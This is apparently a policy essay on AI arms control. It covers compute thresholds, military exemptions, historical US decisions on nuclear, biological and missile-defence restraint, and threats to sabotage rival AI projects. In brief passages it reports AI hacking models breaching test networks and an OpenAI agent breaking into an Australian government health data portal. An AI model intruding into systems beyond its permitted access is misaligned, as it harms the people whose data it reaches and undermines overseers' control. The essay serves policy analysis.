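General models can also stay under a limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing rules count the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. A developer could therefore train a smaller model and let it work longer on each problem. It could also adapt a model that someone else has trained, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

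Training is also becoming more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take less than 10²² in a little over four years.

Governments could respond by setting much lower limits, but these would affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing needed for harmful uses of small models with that needed for common business and academic work. The two overlap so much that a limit low enough to stop the harmful uses would seriously disrupt the ordinary ones.

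### The draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and the data. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that the coalition could monitor. Owners could keep running existing models and train them further using up to 10²³ FLOP.

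The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A system that found every Russian missile launcher would not meet that definition. However, the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so it would cover a narrow system that needed a great deal of computing. Nobody has to report a run below 10²² FLOP, so the draft would miss a system that needed less than that. A navy would have good reason to stay below that threshold, because a rival's inspectors could look at its sonar recordings if it went above.

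The draft might even encourage the project. Research on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged" under the draft if it does not advance general abilities. The examples are peaceful, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but the clause does not exclude weapons. A military that could no longer buy better general models would also have more reason to spend on specialised ones.

Military sites would be open to inspection, but the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, because Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring. The checks mainly target large training runs, so a navy could develop a small detector in an inspected data centre without breaking any rule.

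Hacking models pose a different problem. Scher and colleagues warn that governments need to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking what people are doing with an old one. In 2025 they thought existing models were not yet that dangerous, but models released since then have broken into well-protected test networks. If the agreement took effect today, it would slow the development of better hacking models but leave the current ones in use.

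Scher and colleagues designed the draft to prevent human extinction, so it fits this scenario poorly, though they expect a halt to reduce other dangers, including instability between states. They also suggest that the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. That promise would directly cover one narrow capability, but a state could keep it and still plant hidden access in a rival's networks.

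### Aguirre's plan to allow tools but not AGI

Aguirre wants to prevent AGI and superintelligence but allow "Tool AI", his term for AI that people can control. He thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and extreme capability. He would cap the total computation that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP. He would also cap how fast a system can run, which existing laws do not limit, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, that would still let a single system use about 100,000 H100s.

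Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so courts could make them pay for any harm without proof of fault. A developer could avoid this by showing that a system was weak, narrow or "passive", meaning that it could do little without human direction. A submarine detector would be exempt on two grounds, since it is both narrow and passive. A hacking agent might be exempt if its makers had built it only for hacking, but probably not if they had adapted a general model. In any case, strict liability is a threat to companies and would do little to deter a navy from disarming another country.

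Aguirre recognises that narrow systems can be dangerous. He would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and passive, and regulators could do the same for systems that track submarines or attack command networks. But he also wants governments to invest heavily in secure AI tools, which he sees as a source of national power as well as defence. He suggests a national programme that would use AI to rewrite existing software so that people could prove it was secure. A state that built the tools for this would learn a great deal about where everyone else's software was weak.

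### Military exemptions

Any of these rules would have to apply to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and current laws mostly do not. According to legal research cited in *Beyond Training*, the EU's AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, even to models that companies use only internally. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever builds them. A company that sold a model to both hospitals and an army would have to follow the Act only for the civilian version.

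American states have even less power over such projects. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest of them to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. Even without that exclusion, the US Constitution would not let California decide what the Pentagon or the NSA may build.

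Governments have ordinary reasons for these exemptions, since publishing details of a weapon can make it useless. A government that expected to gain from a narrow lead would have another reason to keep the exemptions.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes the opposite approach of limiting computing for military AI only, with several countries checking compliance. This would spare civilian industry and avoid many of the objections to general limits. But it depends on computing power being more closely related to danger in military systems than in general ones, and Ukraine's small models are some evidence against that. Inspectors would also have to tell military from civilian computing, which would be hard because a navy could train its detector on rented civilian chips.

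### The same tool for attack and repair

An agency with a hacking model would run the same search for flaws whether it wanted to fix a program or break into it. Its staff would then either report what they found or keep it secret, and an inspector watching the chips would not see which they did.

Banning such models would leave hospitals and power companies less able to protect themselves against criminals and any state that broke the ban. Governments could instead agree to report every flaw they found to the software's maker. But a state could report thousands of minor flaws and keep the ten most useful secret, and its rivals would struggle to prove that it had found those ten.

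Other narrow systems have similar dual uses. A navy can use a submarine detector to test how well its own submarines hide. Software that searches satellite images for missile launchers can help check whether a country is obeying an arms treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations to find hidden data centres, and forbids states from interfering with one another's use of them for this purpose. Under such an agreement, each side would have a legitimate reason to build better software for searching the other's territory, and could retrain it to look for missiles.

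### Rules about what a system can do

Governments could avoid some of these problems by regulating dangerous abilities instead of computing power or generality. *The LLM Mirage* argues that they should judge military AI by its demonstrated performance and the conditions of its use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes thresholds based on the harm a model's misuse would probably cause. It suggests a minimum threshold for cyber risk, though important numbers remain uncertain. Most existing thresholds are less precise. Sixteen AI developers made safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published their own limits, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes such limits as largely qualitative.

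Thresholds designed to prevent misuse may also underestimate the danger from a secret government system. The method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for how a developer releases a model. This makes sense for crime, because fewer criminals can use a model that only a few trusted customers have. But if one intelligence agency has a powerful model and nobody else does, the restricted access is a large part of the danger.

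The AI Security Institute's tests show that evaluators can measure hacking ability well enough to rank models and follow their progress. But evaluators need access to the model, which a secret agency would be unlikely to give them. There is no comparable public test of how well AI can find submarines, and a realistic one would need recordings that navies keep secret.

Tests also come late, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues turn to limits on computing, though they would prefer to limit what models can do. Their draft also lets officials test declared models for dangerous abilities in specific domains and pause a training run if the results worry them. This would be a real safeguard for any project large enough to be declared.

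Computing limits would also cover the strongest publicly tested hacking systems, because these are large general models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how much computing their training uses. But Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, an older Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times their proposed limit, and the leading models of 2026 almost certainly needed more. If governments enforced that limit, nobody could legally train a stronger successor in the same way. A rival might still adapt an existing model or find a more efficient method, but would probably progress more slowly.

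This reply is much weaker for systems that would threaten nuclear forces, because the software for finding submarines and mobile launchers may need little computing power. Rivals might still notice the sensors needed to track submarines, but a state could improve its search for launchers with a few dozen chips and satellite images it already has.

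## Have states ever given up an advantage of this kind?

The leading state would have to agree to any rule against seeking a narrow advantage. American leaders had to decide whether to forgo a military advantage at least five times between 1944 and 1972, over the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, biological weapons and missile defence. They kept the atomic bomb and built the hydrogen bomb. They gave up biological weapons and most of their missile defences, but the Soviet Union already had both, so they did not surrender a clear lead in either case.

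### Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill

The physicist Niels Bohr learned about the Allied atomic bomb project after he escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project before the bomb was ready. In a memorandum to Roosevelt, which he later quoted in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

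Bohr reasoned that the lead would not last, because the project had turned out smaller than expected and its methods kept improving. He thought countries would have to be open about their industries and military preparations to prevent a secret race, and that they would accept this only in return for a guarantee of common security. He wanted the country in the lead to make the offer early. In March 1945 he added that if it waited until others were well advanced, the offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

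But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that Bohr did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing weapons. He was asking two wartime leaders to give up their secrecy immediately for an arrangement that nobody had designed.

Roosevelt and Churchill refused in September 1944. In their agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they kept the project secret and said they might use the bomb against Japan. They also ordered enquiries to make sure Bohr was not leaking information to the Russians. The same month, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing the science but keeping the manufacturing and military details secret.

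### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent a warning to the committee advising the government on the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The scientists argued that secrecy could not protect the lead for long because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They also argued that the United States could not count on controlling the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had some.

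They also doubted that more bombs would make the United States safe, because a rival that expected to lose a long race might be tempted to attack first. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If the United States instead destroyed a Japanese city without warning, they thought it would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish the weapon.

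Franck and colleagues told readers who thought an agreement was impossible that the United States should still delay revealing the bomb. Its rivals would then start late and without knowing that the weapon worked, and in five or six years the United States could build a substantial stockpile. Delay could therefore help the United States win the race, even though it might also help bring about an agreement.

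Stimson and his advisers, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, found the recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on weapons policy. Oppenheimer and three other scientists advised that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. The bomb's immediate military use therefore outweighed an arms race that might follow in several years. Franck and colleagues also had to answer a financial argument against restraint, that Congress and the public would expect a return on what the project had cost.

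Stimson moved closer to Bohr's view after Japan surrendered. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he asked how long the United States could safely enjoy its "momentary superiority". He cared less about whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it would be a willing partner by then. Another American proposal of 1945, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, was to stop making atomic bombs if Russia and Britain did the same, and to lock away existing ones.

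### The Baruch Plan

By the end of 1945, the American government was seriously considering international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted a cooperative approach after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviet Union. In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out a detailed plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after the officials who oversaw it.

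The plan would have given a United Nations authority ownership of all uranium and every plant that could help make a bomb. Its designers thought inspections alone would not be enough. Under the plan, any such plant run by a state would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also have spread its plants among countries, so that no state would have them all if the agreement collapsed.

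President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the international authority but added severe punishments that no country could veto. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban that put the steps in nearly the opposite order.

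| | Baruch's proposal | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The authority surveys uranium and thorium supplies, including those in the Soviet Union | All states promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| When the United States destroys its bombs | After the controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
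| If the agreement failed halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet resources | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union may be building some in secret |

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's order of steps as a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave in the early stages having given up very little. Gromyko's order carried the same danger for the United States. His original proposal did not provide for inspections, and American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm. The order of the steps probably mattered more than the argument over the Security Council veto, because the only real punishment for a great power that broke the agreement would be war, and a Security Council vote could not make that war safe.

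Neither side acted as if it expected to succeed. The United States tested bombs at Bikini Atoll that summer and kept making more. In a July letter reproduced by History Matters, Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, warned that such actions looked like "lip service to peace". The Soviet Union had started a crash programme to build its own bomb in August 1945.

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to show how the Soviet position changed. In October 1946, a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission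 approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

A better order of steps might not have saved the agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think several problems would each have been enough to make it fail, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. But any similar agreement would face a problem that came up in these negotiations. Before disarming, the leading state wants proof that its rivals cannot catch up in secret, while its rivals want it to disarm before they reveal what they have.

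### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the American Atomic Energy Commission considered whether to develop a hydrogen bomb. According to a commission memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the new weapon could obliterate an area of 100 square miles or more. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice.

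All eight members of the General Advisory Committee present at its October 1949 meeting opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The majority statement in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949) argued that the danger to humanity "wholly outweigh[ed] any military advantage", since only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate statement calling the weapon evil "in any light" and suggesting that other countries be invited to promise not to develop it. They thought the agreement would not need inspectors inside the Soviet Union, because the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise.

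The committee also considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would build the hydrogen bomb anyway. It argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from trying, and that the United States could retaliate well enough with its large stock of atomic bombs.

The military chiefs found it intolerable that the Soviet Union might have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not. Truman agreed with them in January 1950. R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who attended the meeting where Truman made the decision, recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, said the United States had no choice.

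The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a laboratory that designed American hydrogen bombs, judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. One reason to agree is that the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb in November 1952 that was about 30 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. It could have retaliated with terrible force even if the Soviet Union had reached the hydrogen bomb first. But Truman could not know how long the Soviet Union would take, and its atomic test had just come sooner than his intelligence services expected.

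### Nixon gives up biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and keep only defensive research. He extended the ban to toxins three months later. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* points out that he gave up the programme just as 25 years of work had produced usable weapons. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

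People inside and outside the government made the case for giving up biological weapons. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of the programme, and the National Security Council spent about six months on it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, took his argument to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, whom he knew from the university. He argued that biological weapons added little to America's power because it already had nuclear weapons, but that they could give much poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people. He also argued that if the United States developed them further, it would show other countries how to make them.

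Military officers also had doubts about germ weapons, because weather could carry germs in the wrong direction and an infected army might keep fighting for days before it fell ill. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The decision also had domestic advantages. The public was already angry about chemical weapons after a nerve agent from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, and Nixon wanted to be seen making peace during the Vietnam War. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes.

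Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, note that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The American decision to give them up did not depend on the Soviet Union doing the same, but it helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the weapons worldwide but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

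The cheating does not seem to have given the Soviet Union any power over the United States, which could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cheating in a similar way with a small AI project would be much more dangerous if the hidden system could disable those nuclear forces.

### The treaty against missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defences that covered their whole countries. It allowed each of them two small sites, one around the capital and one protecting a missile field. In 1974 they agreed to reduce this to one site each.

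The main argument for the treaty was that extra missiles cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them, so defences would fail and make the arms race worse. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967. Kosygin objected that there was nothing wrong with defending one's people, but Soviet leaders later accepted limits. Garwin (1973), in *Future Forces and Future Policies*, described the treaty as recognising the "technical reality" that neither country could defend its population and that trying would be counterproductive.

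In the ABM Treaty negotiations, the United States had to accept a much smaller missile defense system than it had sought. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Nixon and Kissinger proposed a limited system in 1969 to protect missile sites and stop small or accidental attacks. The Senate nearly blocked it that August, when Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie. Congress also had little interest in paying for a site to defend Washington. The United States completed one site, in North Dakota, and Congress voted to shut it down almost as soon as it was working.

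Missile defence had some value in the negotiations even though it could not protect the country. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* quotes a senior Pentagon official who called the American system a "catalyst" for the agreement. The Soviet Union had its own system around Moscow, so each side could offer to limit its system in return for limits on the other's. Each could also use satellites to check that the other was complying, because interceptor sites and large radars are hard to hide. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but the United States spotted it in 1983. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

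The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. The two opponents called it immoral to give up an available means of defending Americans, and this view gained support over time. The Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty, 1972-2001*, written by opponents of the agreement, dates the treaty's decline to the early 1980s, when the foundation called for a national missile defence and President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles.

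In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the United States left in June 2002. He argued that the treaty stopped the country from protecting itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Even a small defence now looked useful against such threats, and Russia was too weak to make leaving seem risky. The United States had accepted the treaty's limits for 30 years, until its leaders thought they had more to gain from building defences.

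### Temporary, useless or already matched

The five cases only partly support the obvious explanation, which is that leaders accept limits when their advantage looks temporary or of little use, and refuse them when it looks decisive.

| Case | How useful American leaders thought the weapon was | When they expected a rival to match it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals of 1944 and 1945 | Might end the war with Japan | Estimates from 3 to 20 years | Kept the project secret, then used the bomb |
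| Baruch Plan | Helped offset the larger Soviet army | After several years | Offered to give it up at the end of a long process |
| Hydrogen bomb | Uncertain, but dangerous if only a rival had it | Possibly soon | Built it |
| Biological weapons | Of little use to a nuclear power | Assumed the Soviet Union already had them | Gave them up |
| Missile defence | Of little use against a large attack | The Soviet Union already had some | Limited it for 30 years |

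States' decisions fit fairly well with how useful each advantage was to them. Nixon's other decisions are better evidence for this than the comparison between cases, because the president and the rival were the same. In 1969 he gave up biological weapons completely but kept a stockpile of chemical weapons, which American commanders thought they might need to retaliate on a battlefield. In 1972 he limited missile defences but not the number of warheads on each missile, a technology in which the United States was several years ahead. The Soviet Union caught up in the mid-1970s, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of putting multiple warheads on missiles.

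States did not reliably hold back when they expected rivals to catch up. Bohr, Franck and Stimson all told the US government that its lead was temporary, and it still kept the bomb. In 1949, Truman's main reason for building a hydrogen bomb was his fear that the Soviet Union would soon have one. Leaders seem to treat a temporary lead as a reason to hurry unless they expect an agreement to restrain their rivals. They found it easier to hold back once the rival already had the weapon and neither side gained much from it.

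High cost and the fear of proliferation encouraged restraint in some cases but not in others. The expense of missile defence helped its opponents in Congress, but the money already spent on the atomic bomb became an argument for using it. The United States ended its biological weapons programme partly out of concern that poorer countries would acquire these cheap weapons. It had much more to lose from their spread than to gain. Scientists warned in 1945 that other countries would copy the atomic bomb, but few could then afford to do so quickly.

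In both 1969 and 1972, American leaders could feel safe without the weapon they were giving up because the United States could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons are much less useful once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which a better system stops being useful. A government might therefore never feel that it had enough AI. It would be especially hard to persuade a government to hold back if the AI system threatened the nuclear forces that had made earlier restraint feel safe.

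### Five decisions by one country

Five cases cannot prove a general rule, especially when they were chosen because their outcomes are well known. In all five, the United States was the state being persuaded and the Soviet Union was its main rival. A dictatorship with a secret lead might decide differently. The cases also affected one another. Truman might have considered the hydrogen bomb differently if the Baruch Plan had succeeded, and negotiators in 1972 had learned from more than 25 years of failures. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early attempt at nuclear control as close to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed its result.

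It is also hard to judge a weapon's usefulness separately from the decision to give it up. A president who gives up a weapon has good reason to call it useless, and officials who opposed the decision may exaggerate what the weapon could have done. The biological weapons worked well enough for the Soviet Union to keep developing them for two decades. American leaders thought they could do without them, but a government with a weaker nuclear force might have disagreed.

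In the five American cases, no government gave up a weapon that it thought would let it overrule its main rival, but other cases could change the conclusion. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as its wars in the region were ending and its white-minority government was preparing to give up power. It was the only nuclear power in its region, so it gave up a real advantage, though not one that would have let it control the world. Leaders may also have quietly decided not to develop some weapons, leaving historians little evidence.

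## What could still persuade states to change course?

A state with a narrow lead in AI is unlikely to hold back just because other countries object. It might hold back if it doubted that the lead would give it control, or if it feared what its rivals or its own officials would do. Its main rival already wants it to stop, as do many middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but cannot compete at the AI frontier alone. These countries need a way to influence the leading state.

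### Arguments for the leading state

Advisers could tell the leading state that its lead will not last. American leaders heard the same about the atomic bomb and kept it anyway. The argument is stronger if the state would need much longer to turn its lead into a military advantage than the lead will last, as might be true of a navy that needed years to put enough sensors in the ocean.

The leader might then do better to trade its advantage while it still has one. It could offer not to deploy the sensors if its rival accepted the same limit and allowed inspections. But a rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to give anything in return. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks about cooperation.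 The leader would therefore have to make its offer early, when it is also most confident of winning.

A frightened rival might also attack first even if the leader had no plan to rule anyone, so the leader has a reason to reassure it. For example, the US Navy could promise to keep AI-guided drones out of the waters where China keeps its missile submarines, and China could partly check this with its own sensors. A leader that did want control could instead avoid an attack by hiding the project. The warning that a rival might attack is therefore most likely to work for projects that are hard to hide, such as a missile shield.

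Theft is a more familiar danger. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. A month later, North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers around the world, including many in Britain's National Health Service. A stolen AI model could do more lasting damage because it could keep finding new flaws after everyone had repaired the old ones. The danger of theft is a weaker argument in the case of a submarine detector, since a thief would also need the ships and sensors that supply its data.

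However, a government that fears theft may simply guard its tools more carefully. After WannaCry, the US government published its rules for deciding which software flaws to disclose, but kept the right to withhold some flaws.

The people who control the system could also turn it on their own government. Legislators, generals and the heads of competing agencies have reason to worry about this, whatever they think of foreign policy. The same risk might even persuade a dictator, because a ruler who feared a coup would not want one intelligence chief reading the whole leadership's messages. But the ruler might respond by taking personal control of the system, which would make it more dangerous to everyone else.

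Fear of theft or a coup is therefore more likely to change who holds the system than to stop a state from building it. The best argument against building it is that it probably would not give the state control of the world, and rivals can strengthen that argument by protecting their nuclear forces.

### Threatening the leader with sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can deter a bid for domination by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. In IAPS's summary, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, so they will stop it by force. They might hack its data centres or bomb the computers and power supplies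 it needs for training. If every state expects this, none should gain by trying to develop superintelligence alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers already deter one another with the threat of sabotage, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can retaliate against an attacker's cities after a nuclear attack, but it must sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, which requires knowing when that will be.

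CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, considers what the United States might do if China were about to build AGI first. Jacob Stokes, its lead author and a former White House official, wants the government to examine options that include diplomacy, stealing the technology, cyberattacks and military strikes. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missile and bomb strikes the most dangerous option. He has also urged American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

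Both works are about very advanced AI. The threat would be much weaker against a small, hidden system. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival has a 95 per cent chance of finding a huge data centre, a 60 per cent chance of daring to attack it, and an 80 per cent chance of ending the project if it attacks. Its overall chance of stopping the project would be about 46 per cent, and would be lower if the project were harder to find.

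Now suppose the project is developing a narrow system in an ordinary military building. The rival might have a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and an attack might have only a 30 per cent chance of ending the project because the developers could keep copies elsewhere. If the rival is equally willing to attack, it would stop the project less than 2 per cent of the time.

The rival would also have less time to act, because a small specialised model might take only hours or days to train, while a leading general model takes months. If the leader's advantage is in hacking, the leader can also use its best model to defend its networks, so cyber sabotage may be the hardest method for its rival to use.

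Threatening sabotage would be more credible against equipment that takes years to build, such as a network of drones or satellites for tracking submarines, because a rival could jam or disable it before it was complete. The threat would do little to stop a state from getting better at finding mobile missile launchers, since that might require no new equipment.

### How sabotage could lead to war

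Even a limited attack could start a larger war. A cyberattack on a military data centre might also disable computers that warn of nuclear missiles, and the victim might take that for the start of a first strike. A rival that suspected a secret project but did not know its location might attack several sites, most of them unrelated to the project.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are poor evidence that one nuclear power could safely bomb another's, because Iran was already in a conflict and neither host country has nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an American arms analyst, warned that striking Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

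*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, responded to the CNAS report by calling talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It treated the report as close to official thinking because people from CNAS have often moved into government. The article is not Chinese policy, but it suggests that Beijing may take a threat meant to deter it as evidence that the United States is planning an attack. China could respond by moving its projects underground, where the threat would be even less effective.

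An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence breaks down if the first state to build AGI gains a huge and lasting advantage. Each side would then have an incentive to use an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from building AGI first. A lead in AI short of AGI would usually be too small and brief to create that much pressure. But a state might feel the same pressure if it thought its rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if neither was close to AGI.

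A safer way for a rival to discourage the leader is to make its own nuclear forces harder to disable, for example with more decoys and better-isolated command systems. These measures work even against a system the rival has never found. They also need no agreement and threaten the leader less than bombing or new warheads would. The rival might show the leader enough of them to make a disarming attack look hopeless, while keeping the details secret.

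### The middle powers' wager

Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, so a dominant state could coerce them more easily than it could Russia or China. They have less hope than the superpowers of winning the contest, and they would lose much of their independence whichever superpower won. This gives them perhaps the strongest reason to object to the whole contest.

Some middle powers might still decide to support the likely winner, a strategy that analysts of AI geopolitics call the "vassal's wager". In a race to superintelligence, this would work only if their patron won, kept control of its AI and avoided a devastating war. Even then, nothing could stop the patron from ignoring its allies' sovereignty later.

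Backing a patron would look like a safer wager to middle powers in a contest over narrow systems, because the patron would be less likely to lose control of its AI. That could make them less willing to oppose the contest. But a patron without AGI would still depend on other countries' bases, factories and workers, so its allies would keep some bargaining power after it won.

They also have bargaining power now. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips use. If these suppliers acted together, they could make it much harder for either superpower to expand its computing power. Sytsma's simulations for RAND suggest that withholding supplies can slow a leader considerably if AI has not yet started to improve itself.

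Geography gives other countries influence over the search for submarines. During the Cold War, the United States ran underwater listening stations in Iceland, Wales and Newfoundland. Tracking submarines across the North Atlantic or the western Pacific would still be easier with help from countries on those coasts. Those countries could refuse to host equipment for tracking missile submarines, or allow it only if the data stayed under joint control.

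Much of this influence could shrink. A state can keep using the chips it has already bought, and a narrow system may not need many. Satellites and underwater drones might replace some shore stations. China is also trying to build its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's claim that this is why China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy. He thinks China is probably many years behind, though he has an interest in making American export controls look successful.

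Middle powers would also find it hard to act together. So far, the Netherlands has used its control over chipmaking machines largely in line with American policy, refusing to sell the most advanced ones to China. If it tried to restrict sales to the United States too, Washington could threaten its trade or military protection. If several suppliers refused together, they would be harder to punish, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

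A more modest aim for middle powers would be to join the arrangements that the superpowers make for themselves. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it would not include Australia. Middle powers could ask for the same warnings and offer technical experts to help investigate.

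### Limits that need no agreement on AGI

Governments disagree about whether AGI is close and whether anyone could control it, but they could still agree on how states may use narrower systems, or on who may use them. Four measures would each deal with part of the problem.

| Measure | What it could help prevent | Who would have to accept it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
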